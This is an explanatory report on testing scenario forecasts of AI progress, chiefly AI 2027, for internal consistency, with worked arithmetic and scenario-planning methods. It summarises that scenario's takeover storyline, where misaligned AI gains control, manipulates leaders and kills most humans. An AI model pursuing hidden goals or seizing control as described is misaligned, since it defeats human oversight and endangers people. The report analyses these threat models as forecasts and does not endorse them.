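# Can narrative scenario forecasts of AI progress be judged by internal consistency?

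## What a scenario forecast claims and what consistency means

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of the future, offered as a prediction. In artificial intelligence (AI), such stories follow the growth of AI capabilities month by month and describe how companies and governments respond. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in which AI overtakes humans at every cognitive task before the end of 2027. Most of the events in such a story are still in the future when it is published, so its first readers cannot compare it with what happened. They can check its internal consistency, which means whether its parts can all be true together, given its own premises. For example, they can check whether the pace of research in the story fits the lead that one company holds over another, but this does not show whether the events are likely.

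### How a scenario forecast differs from other forecasts

The simplest forecast is one probability for one event. On the platform Metaculus, for example, 185 forecasters together gave a 98% chance that an AI system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. Such a forecast makes only one claim, so it can't contradict itself. It also doesn't describe how the event would come about.

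A quantitative model computes its forecast from stated inputs. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, maintains one. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model's original version predicted when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The main input was the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's equations keep its quantities consistent with one another, which a story does not do by itself. But a model's makers may not adopt its output as their own forecast. In April 2025, two versions of the team's earlier model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, put his own median at 2030 because he allowed for the possibility that the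 model was wrong or left things out. He explains this in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Planning scenarios are the most similar to scenario forecasts, but they make a much weaker claim. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines a scenario as a "coherent, internally consistent, and plausible description of a possible future state of the world", and adds that scenarios carry no likelihoods. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise presents five futures as tools for testing policy and leaves their likelihood out of scope. One of the five, "Take-Off", resembles AI 2027 in that developers race, safety is neglected and AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

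In this tradition, consistency helps to decide which futures are worth writing up. For the original set of scenarios, built in 2023, the Office took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and threw out the implausible or incoherent combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, but nobody ranked the 13 by probability.

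A reader may also use a scenario forecast this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, advises officials to treat forecasts of advanced AI as aids for structuring scenarios. But using a forecast this way does not change what its forecasters have claimed.

### AI 2027 and its claim

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They published it on 3 April 2025 with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The foreword states that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that neither ending is a recommendation. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but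 that their median dates were somewhat later. AGI here means roughly an AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its AI research. Early in 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, narrowing OpenBrain's lead. Within about a year, automated coding leads to superintelligence. Warning signs then suggest that the AI is misaligned, or pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and by 2030 the AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to adopt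 a safer design, and its AI turns out to be aligned.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland explained how much of the story the team was predicting. They wanted it to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the large matters, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. They thought many of the details were unlikely, but included them because a concrete story requires specific choices. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI has in the story.

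He also explained why a writer cannot just choose the most likely event at every step. If each month has a 3% chance of some drastic event, a writer who works this way would never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so the story would be calmer than the future usually is.

The authors are also less confident about the later parts of the story. They call the part up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than the rest, and they say progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than they wrote. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. A fault in the events of 2026 therefore counts against a firmer claim than the same fault in 2029 would.

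### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value. The median is the point with half the probability on each side. The two differ for AGI dates because AGI can arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner. The following numbers are invented to show this.

| AGI arrives in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2035 | Later or never |
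|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 22% | 16% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Running total | 10% | 32% | 48% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027 and still think there is a 68% chance that AGI will arrive after that year.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, faster than about four in five of the possibilities. A scenario can fit that description and still be set in the most likely year. In the table, 2027 is the mode, and it is also the 80th percentile for speed because the running total passes 20% during that year.

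The difference between a mode and a median matters when people judge how a forecast has moved. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the old mode of 2027 with newer medians, which made the change look larger than it was.

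### Four kinds of internal consistency

A story can be internally inconsistent in several ways, and each requires a different check. Most of these checks apply to the first half of AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission.

Logical consistency means that no statement in the story contradicts another. For example, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2 to the public. If a later scene showed ordinary customers using Agent-2 that same month, with no release or leak in between, the story would contradict itself. A careful reader can find such contradictions without knowing anything about AI.

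A story is arithmetically consistent if its rates, dates and shares add up. AI 2027 measures the speed of research with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields what 1.5 weeks would have yielded unaided. AI 2027 also gives an example with a multiplier of 100. If ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year, the faster research would halve it every 3.65 days. If ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years, the faster research would reach them after 18.25 to 36.5 days. Dividing the original periods by 100 gives these figures, so the example is arithmetically consistent.

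Causal consistency requires that a stated cause has its stated effect everywhere in the story, even where this is awkward for the plot. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* charges that Chinese AI in the scenario is always misaligned and only American AI has a chance of being aligned. This could become a causal objection, but the pattern is not yet an inconsistency. In the race ending, both countries' systems are misaligned. In the slowdown ending, the story explains the different result by having OpenBrain slow down and change its design. The objection would succeed if DeepCent took the same precautions and still failed, with no cause given. As it stands, the pattern is better evidence of the authors' choices than of a break in the logic.

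Behavioural consistency means that people and institutions act on the aims and knowledge the story gives them. In AI 2027, the only people who know Agent-2's full abilities are the team itself, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company. China's leaders had earlier debated whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, since they expected to get only one chance. Their decision to steal Agent-2 fits their aims and knowledge. A street protest that month against Agent-2's secret hacking skills would be inconsistent, because the protesters could not have known about them.

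### Internal consistency and external checks

An external check compares a scenario's premises or predictions with evidence from outside it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the real leading laboratories are very close together, and that it is badly wrong to portray a single front-runner with rivals three or more months behind. This objection could be entirely right even if the story contains no contradiction. Conversely, the author could make a mistake in combining premises that all match the real world today.

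The same post records the authors' reply that gaps will widen once access to the best models starts to compound. Readers can check this reply in both ways, by looking for outside evidence that real gaps are widening and by calculating from the story's own numbers whether its speed-ups are large enough to produce the gaps it describes.

The line between internal and external objections is less clear where a story leaves something unstated. For example, a reader may call the theft of weights inconsistent because they doubt the weights would help DeepCent much, given its older chips. That objection is external if the doubt rests on the reader's own beliefs about chips. To show an inconsistency, the reader has to derive the conflict from what the story states, or name the premise they added. Many arguments about whether a scenario "makes sense" mix internal and external objections. The IPCC definition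 lists "internally consistent" and "plausible" as separate requirements.

### The conjunction rule

A story cannot be more probable than its least probable part, however well its parts fit together. Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so the probability of both can be at most the probability of A. This is the conjunction rule, which people in experiments often break when a story is detailed. A set of probabilities that obeys this and the other rules of probability is called coherent. If the AI's particular goals in AI 2027 have a probability of at most 20%, then so does the whole story.

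Adding steps to a story lowers its probability further. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The story is more likely to fail at some step than to come true, even though each step is likely given the ones before it.

The phrase "given that all the earlier ones have happened" is essential. If 90% is the chance of each step taken alone, multiplying is correct only when the steps are independent, and in a scenario they rarely are. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research proves easy to automate, in which case each of the ten steps has a 98% chance, and a 20% chance that it proves hard, in which case each has a 58% chance. Each step taken alone still has a 90% chance, but the chance of all ten is now about 65%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.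 It would be 90% if all ten depended only on one common cause, and zero if exactly one step always failed. Ten separate figures of 90% therefore show little more than that the whole story has at most a 90% chance, and a critic who multiplies them without asking how the steps are related may put its probability far too low.

### Path and outcome

The ceiling applies to the path, the particular chain of events a scenario describes, and not to the outcome, which other paths may also reach. If a hundred different paths lead to the same outcome and each has a probability of 0.4%, the outcome has a probability of 40%. Lifland relies on this distinction when he discusses the race ending. In his view, human extinction is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AI, and the bioweapon is only the mechanism chosen for the scenario. Finding the bioweapon far-fetched is therefore not enough to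 reject the claim about extinction.

The team's tabletop exercises illustrate the same point. Participants play governments and companies, starting in April 2027 of the story, and the project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most runs end with superintelligence, but by different routes. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not others, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Every run begins from a position the designers chose, in which an American company has already built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it, so how often an outcome occurs can't be used to estimate its probability.

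A superhuman coder is a good candidate for a shared step, one that many or all plausible paths to an outcome need. Doubt about a shared step lowers the probability of the outcome. The month of a theft is usually a detail of one path, so doubting it makes only that path less likely.

An April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, mostly drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, summarises the dispute over scenario forecasts. Proponents say that specific milestones force critics to identify the steps they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both claims can be true. A critic who gives each of ten steps a 90% chance, conditional on the earlier ones, finds every step plausible but should give the whole path only about a 35% chance. Proponents can fairly ask that critic for the ten probabilities, and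 for a judgement on which steps would also be necessary on every other route to the same outcome.

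## The case for testing consistency, and the methods for doing it

Scenario planners expect a scenario to be consistent before anyone uses it. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, describes consistency as a substitute for empirical validation and a safeguard against arbitrary scenarios. She adds that consistency is necessary for plausibility but not sufficient. On this view, a contradiction is a reason to repair or reject a scenario, but passing a consistency test only makes the scenario worth evaluating further.

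Kosow wrote about planning scenarios, but the same reasoning applies to a scenario forecast until its events are due. Anyone who wants to act on AI 2027's warning of a takeover by 2030 has to judge the warning before then.

### What scenario planners check

In *Scenario Planning*, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker recommends that companies use scenarios to counter overconfidence and tunnel vision. His consistency checks cover trends, outcomes and actors.

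A planner first checks whether the trends fit the time frame. Suppose that in a scenario running from 2026 to 2028, AI companies power their data centres from new nuclear plants that take eight years to build. The move to nuclear power may be real, but plants started in 2026 wouldn't be finished by 2028, so the planner has to lengthen the scenario or drop the plants.

The planner then checks whether the outcomes can occur together. A scenario in which AI replaces a third of office workers but hardly any firms adopt it fails this check, because firms have to adopt AI before it can replace their staff.

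Finally, the planner asks whether the main actors would stay in the positions the scenario assigns to them. If a government is losing a race it regards as vital and has the means to sabotage the leader, a scenario in which it does nothing for three years describes a situation that would soon change.

Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe where a check of this kind fits into "intuitive logics", a popular method for building scenarios. A team lists what it regards as fixed and what it regards as uncertain, and draws arrows to show which factors influence which. It groups the linked factors into clusters and picks the two that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty. Two outcomes for each cluster give four scenarios. The team can then ask what competitors, regulators, customers and suppliers would do to protect their interests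 as each scenario unfolds, a step Wright and Goodwin call optional. This step is hard to skip in a story about an AI race, because much of the plot consists of companies and governments reacting to one another.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* includes its own version of the check on actors, the question "Is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. The AI Futures Project accepts that real actors blunder and fail to coordinate, but wants the writer to state the reason whenever an actor passes up an obvious opportunity. A reader commented under the post that the test is useless for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to the reader to follow ego more than national interest. This objection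 limits the check but doesn't refute it, because a story about an erratic president can be consistent if the writer makes him erratic from the start and not only when the plot needs it.

Kosow more systematically distinguishes four places where contradictions can occur. A scenario can contradict itself. Two scenarios in the same set can contradict each other, for example if competition speeds up research in one and slows it down in the other for no stated reason. A story can contradict the numbers that accompany it. The writers' picture of how the world works can also differ from the model behind the numbers, even if both give similar results. All four can arise with AI 2027, which has two endings and many figures, and whose authors also maintain a quantitative model. For instance, SE Gyges' complaint that only American AI turns out aligned is partly about whether the two endings treat the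 United States and China alike.

Her other criterion is traceability, which means that a reader can find out which future developments the team considered, how it assumed they influence one another, why it combined them as it did, and why it chose these scenarios over others. Outsiders need this information to test consistency. If a government in a story takes over an AI company and the writers never explain what they think drives such decisions, a reader can't tell whether the takeover conflicts with the government's earlier restraint.

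### Writing the story out

AI scenario writers also argue from experience that writing a future out in full exposes faults that nobody notices in an outline.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time. They started with the period up to mid-2025, wrote the next one, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. They report that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was.

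Writing forwards makes each period start from the situation the previous one left behind, but it is less good at catching things that should have happened earlier. Those need a second draft. When the AI Futures Project was working on the scenario that followed AI 2027, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. When they reached that point, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist yet. They went back and inserted a crash programme to develop it. They say this made the scenario more consistent and changed which policies they regarded as urgent.

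The tabletop exercises test how the actors in a scenario would behave. Someone playing the Chinese government will look for moves that a single author focused on the plot may not have considered. The AI Futures Project says the exercises are useful partly because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role, so the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium. Their value depends on how well the players understand the people they are playing.

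Daniel Kokotajlo has also asked a critic, Vitalik Buterin, to take the same test. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued that humanity would have better defences than AI 2027 allows. In a comment in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) challenged him to write his own version, with one page on the defensive technologies that people could start building now, one page on where events depart from the original, and one to three pages on what happens after that, up to about 2035. In those last pages, Buterin would have to explain either how the misaligned AI systems fail to take over even though political and corporate leaders trust them, or why the leaders never come to trust them.

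Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would "run into a bunch of problems" and find his strategy hard to carry out, though he hoped he was wrong. As an example, he said Buterin might write that people use AI analysts to resist the persuasion of Consensus-1, the AI that the American and Chinese systems design together in the race ending. Buterin would then have to say who builds these analysts and when. If nobody could build them until 2028, OpenBrain's AI might by then already be working to undermine anyone who tried.

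A challenge like this can find a missing step, because "people will have defensive tools" is easy to write in an essay and much harder to write as a sequence of events. But Buterin would have to work within the premises of Kokotajlo's scenario. If only OpenBrain has AI capable of building the tools, the defence may fail for that reason, and a critic who expects several companies to have such AI would not run into the same problem. A failed attempt would therefore show that the defence conflicts with AI 2027's premises, not that it would fail in reality.

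Writing a scenario also has a weakness as a test of consistency, because a good writer can skip over gaps. The AI Futures Project concedes that people who write a scenario may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. Structured methods make gaps harder to skip by requiring a separate judgement on every relation between the scenario's parts.

### Testing outcomes in pairs

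Morphological analysis is the simpler of two such methods. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it in the middle of the twentieth century, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it for policy problems. It works as follows:

1. The team lists the elements of the problem, such as the pace of capability gains or the degree of government control.
2. It lists the possible states of each element.
3. It draws up a table that sets every state against every state of the other elements. This table is called a cross-consistency matrix.
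4. For each pair of states, the team decides whether the two could occur together.
5. It removes every combination that contains a pair it has ruled out. What remains is the set of consistent scenarios.

The method saves a lot of work when there are many possible scenarios, because there are then far fewer pairs to judge than combinations. The Government Office for Science's original AI scenarios had five uncertainties with two outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations and 40 pairs. The Office used the method, citing Ritchey, to reduce the 32 combinations to 13. Its 2026 update has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which makes 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

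It also means that a few judgements can have large effects. With five two-way uncertainties, ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, so a single mistaken ruling could remove a quarter of the possible futures before any scenarios are written. Four rulings can reduce the 32 combinations to 13 if they overlap in the right way. The Office does not say how many pairs it ruled out, and it used a second technique, impact mapping, alongside this one.

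Ritchey distinguishes pairs that contradict each other logically from pairs that are merely very unlikely in practice. This is close to the distinction between internal and external objections. It is a contradiction to say both that no company has automated its research and that OpenBrain has. But a team that rules out "tight government control" alongside "fast progress" is relying on its knowledge of governments, since both could be true. If the same table contains both kinds of exclusion, a reader who sees only the remaining scenarios can't tell which kind eliminated the others.

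Checking pairs can also miss contradictions among three or more elements. Suppose a scenario gives each of three companies 40% of the world's AI chips. Any two of these shares are compatible, since they add up to 80%, but all three add up to 120%, which is impossible.

### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed a method called cross-impact balance. As Kosow describes it, experts rate the effect of each state of one element on each state of another, from strongly hindering to strongly promoting, and write down their reasons. The analysis then finds the combinations of states that support one another.

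For example, a scenario might have three elements, each with two possible states. Capability gains can be fast or slow, one company can be far ahead or several can be close together, and government control can be tight or light. The scores below are invented and run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| Influence of | Gains: fast | Gains: slow | Lead: one company | Lead: several | Control: tight | Control: light |
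|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains: fast | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Gains: slow | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Lead: one company | +2 | −2 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Lead: several | −1 | +1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Control: tight | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Control: light | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

Each number needs a reason. The +2 from fast gains to a single leader might reflect a belief that a company whose AI speeds up its own research gets further ahead of the others. The +2 from a single leader to tight control might reflect a belief that a government finds one dominant company both alarming and easy to supervise.

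To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores each state receives from the other states in the combination to get its impact sum. The analyst then does the same for the alternative state of each element. The combination passes if no alternative has a higher impact sum than the state it would replace.

Take fast gains, one company ahead and tight control. Fast gains receive +2 from the single leader and −1 from tight control, which makes +1. Slow gains would receive −2 and +1, or −1, so fast gains are the better supported state. The other two elements work in the same way:

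| Combination | Impact sums for gains | Impact sums for lead | Impact sums for control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one company, tight | fast +1, slow −1 | one +3, several −3 | tight +3, light −3 | Passes |
| Fast, one company, light | fast +2, slow −2 | one +1, several −1 | light −3, tight +3 | Fails |

The second combination fails because it has light government control, while fast gains and a dominant company both push towards tight control. A cross-consistency matrix might well have kept this combination, since neither fast gains nor a dominant company makes light control impossible. Cross-impact balance rejects it because the two pressures add up and nothing offsets them. Kosow notes that a pair of developments can be consistent under one method and inconsistent under another, so calling a scenario "consistent" means little without naming the test.

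Only one other combination of the eight passes: slow gains, several companies close together and light control. The example therefore has two stable futures, and in each the elements reinforce one another. An analyst who considered each element separately might have expected all eight combinations to be possible.

A combination that fails the consistency test can still occur for a while. A government may take months to notice that one company is far ahead, and during those months gains are fast, the lead is large and control is light. Kosow reports that some researchers who study social and technical transitions object to consistency tests because such inconsistencies can be signs of coming change. For a story with dates, the method works better as a test of how long a situation can last. The impact sums also show which element is under pressure, in this case control, so a writer can check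 whether it changes next. If the combination lasts five years in the story, the writer has to explain why the government does not react.

### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known application of cross-impact balance was to the storylines in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which climate researchers had used for years. The IPCC had developed these storylines about population, economic growth and technology by intuitive reasoning. Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler later reconstructed from the published storylines what the IPCC had assumed about how these factors influence one another, then used the method to test the storylines for consistency.

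Kosow reports that the storylines varied widely in their internal consistency, although the IPCC's own definition requires scenarios to be consistent. Kosow also reports that several fully consistent combinations were missing from the IPCC's set.

The missing scenarios are arguably the more important finding, because a careful reader might notice a weak storyline but can't notice one that nobody wrote. AI 2027 could also be missing scenarios. Its authors chose two endings, and a search through all the combinations of its main elements might turn up others that fit its premises equally well. The search would show how much of the outcome follows from the premises and how much from the choice of branches, though it wouldn't show that the authors had made a mistake.

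Any test of this kind leaves some room for doubt, because prose rarely states how strongly one factor affects another. Whoever reconstructs the assumptions has to turn phrases into scores, and another reader might choose different scores.

### Whose beliefs the test uses

Critics can object that the scores in cross-impact balance are expert judgements. If so, the method compares a scenario with the scorers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

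In the example above, changing one belief is enough to reverse which combination passes. Suppose a second expert thinks that a dominant company uses its influence to keep regulators away. She changes the effect of a single leader from +2 to −2 for tight control, and from −2 to +2 for light control. With fast gains, tight control now has an impact sum of 1 − 2 = −1, and light control has −1 + 2 = +1. The combination of fast gains, one company and light control therefore passes, while the version with tight control fails.

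The method therefore cannot establish that a future is impossible, but its defenders can reply that it shows where experts disagree. Before scoring, the two experts might have argued about whether the scenario "makes sense". Afterwards they know that they disagree about how a dominant company would affect regulation, and they can look for evidence from other industries. They also know that they agree on the combination of slow gains, several companies and light control, which passes under both sets of scores. An analyst can vary the doubtful scores and report which results stay the same.

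The reply depends on people being able to see and understand the scores. Kosow studied two projects that combined cross-impact balance with computer simulation, one on the German environment up to 2030 and one on Lima's water supply up to 2040. She interviewed 32 participants and outside stakeholders. The interviewees could easily trace which future developments the teams had considered. Outsiders and people without training in the method found it much harder to trace how the teams thought these developments affected one another, or why particular combinations had emerged. Even members of the groups that built the scenarios had only a rough understanding of the procedure.

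The projects produced scenarios with high internal consistency by the method's own standard. But in Lima, the team deliberately abandoned the consistent structure for one of its four scenarios because it needed the participants to support the set. A scenario published from a rigorous process can therefore still contain a combination that the process rejected.

### Evidence that scenarios help

Much of the case for consistency tests assumes that better-made scenarios lead to better decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios.

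The evidence it did find was mostly favourable but thin. Only one study measured how scenario use related to organisations' performance. It found that in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This was a correlation, and profitable firms may simply have more time and money for planning. Other studies found that participants learned something. At workshops for a Californian water agency, for example, managers came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond.

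None of this shows whether consistency checks make a forecast more accurate, because the review covered the use of scenarios in organisations. The IPCC case is better evidence for the narrower claim that the checks find faults experienced authors overlook, though it is a single case.

The review also cites Postma and Liebl's argument that standard scenario methods tend to exclude surprising or paradoxical developments because they look inconsistent. In another study, of 22 scenario exercises, all but one of those that included surprises had used an intuitive process, and none of those based on models included any. This does not prove that formal methods remove surprises, since teams that want them may prefer intuitive methods to begin with. But it fits the worry that a strict consistency check will discard futures that only look impossible. The European Environment Agency adds that claims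 of inconsistency can be highly subjective and may not hold up when a larger group discusses them.

People may not even mean the same thing by the elements they are comparing. In a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, two observers found three contradictory interpretations of the scenario axes. The project continued without resolving the contradictions, and its publications treated the axes in different ways. If experts filling in a cross-impact table had the same confusion, their scores would look precise but measure different things. One expert could take "government control" to mean inspections, for instance, and another could take it to mean nationalisation.

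### Why a plan has to be consistent

A contradiction does more damage to a plan than to a forecast, because the forecast outcome may still come about by another path. A plan lists steps to follow in order, so if one step requires something that no earlier step provides, nobody can carry out the plan as written.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario of this kind. It came out in July 2026, and its authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean from the AI 2027 team. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter what *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

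Plan A is presented primarily as a recommendation. The team behind it does not expect governments to adopt it, but does predict what would happen if they did. The team wrote it as a story partly to test it. They think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. The missing verification technology is a flaw of this kind. A list of policies could have begun with "agree to a pause", and readers might never have asked how each country would know that the other had stopped.

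Parts of a plan that are sensible alone can also work against each other. Public research lets companies catch up and lets governments see what is happening, but it may also help a secret project catch up and break the agreement. The plan is consistent only if its safeguards against secret projects are strong enough to offset the help that public research gives them. Separate published supplements cover covert projects, verification and transparency, so readers can examine whether the three fit together.

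Schoemaker's question about actors needs adjusting for this scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America makes only good choices in it, while everyone else follows their incentives, which includes trying to thwart the plan. This is a reasonable way to test advice to the American government, because the authors have to assume the government takes the advice to work out what would follow. The check on actors then applies to China, the companies and any other country that might gain by cheating. It is no help in predicting what America will do, since the authors have fixed that in advance.

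The news site Semafor wrote that Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in what it requires of world leaders. The AI Futures Project largely accepts this external objection. It describes Plan A as what should happen, not what will, and claims only that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for".

They also don't claim that a consistent plan is a good one. They compare the requirement to the rules for bidding on a construction contract. A firm has to submit a blueprint, a cost breakdown and calculations showing that the building will stand. The client can reject a bid without them, but a complete bid may still lose to a better one. They warn writers against becoming too attached to one scenario, since even a writer's best guess may be unlikely, and recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

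## A worked check of whether AI 2027's capability gains fit its race

AI 2027 contains enough figures to test whether OpenBrain's research gains fit its race with DeepCent. The test is whether research goes fast enough to reach the story's milestones on time, whether it produces the lead that OpenBrain holds, and whether officials act in a way that fits this lead. Except where noted, the calculations below are this report's own, based on the scenario's figures.

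### The figures

The table lists OpenBrain's progress multiplier alongside DeepCent's position. The figures up to September 2027 come from the half of the story that Manuel reposted, and the later ones come from the two endings by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | – | Six months behind | China has 12% of the world total, and almost half of that works for DeepCent |
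| January 2027 | 3 | – | – |
| February 2027 | – | Steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent |
| March 2027 | 4 | – | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 and "half the pace" | OpenBrain has 20%, China 10% |
| September 2027 | 50 | Two months behind | – |
| October 2027 | 70 | Two months behind | – |
| November 2027 | – | Three months behind (race ending) | OpenBrain has 50% (slowdown ending) |

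The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. About half of AI progress comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the story. A multiplier of 10 in June therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

Most of the computing figures fit together. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) projects that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later, which implies about 74 million in August 2027. In the scenario, China has 10% of the total that month, and 60% of China's share, equal to 5 million H100s, is in a single guarded zone. These figures imply a world total of 83 million, which is close enough to 74 million for rounded figures.

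One footnote conflicts with Dean's forecast. It gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100-equivalents in September 2027, but Dean expects the whole world to have that many in December and the leading company to have 15 to 20 million. The footnote also says that Agent-4, OpenBrain's September model, took about three weeks to train. If that estimate is based on 100 million H100-equivalents, training with a fifth as many would take about fifteen weeks and would have had to start around the beginning of June. The race does not depend on this mistake, because the main text gives OpenBrain about twice China's computing power, not the twelve times implied by the footnote.

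### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. The AI researcher matches the best humans at every part of AI research and is faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long this step should take in *Takeoff Forecast*. They guessed how long people would need without AI help or extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed them up.

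Their guess for the human-only time combines three cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so the step takes no time. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which people could build in about two years. In the remaining 60%, OpenBrain needs either much more efficient training or a scientific advance, which they guess would take about five years. They summarise this as a 15% chance of zero and otherwise a median of four years. Including the chance of zero lowers the overall median to about 3.4 years, which roughly matches the 3.5 years in the story's text.

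AI 2027 sets the research speed multiplier at 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman researcher, with exponential growth in between as the work gets done. The 42 months of human-only work would take 8.4 months if the multiplier stayed at 5, and 1.7 months if it were 25 from the start. The total with a rising multiplier is between these, and more of the time goes into the early work, when research is slowest. If the work is divided into four equal parts, they take about 1.7, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 months, or 4.2 months in total.

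The general formula, for a step that takes H months unaided while the multiplier rises from a to b, is:

time = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For this step the formula gives 42 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or about 4.2 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues state about four months, and in the story the step takes five. The formula also works for the two later steps, in which OpenBrain first builds a superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human researcher, and then artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

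| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calculated time | Time in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.5 years | 5 to 25 | 4.2 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1 month |

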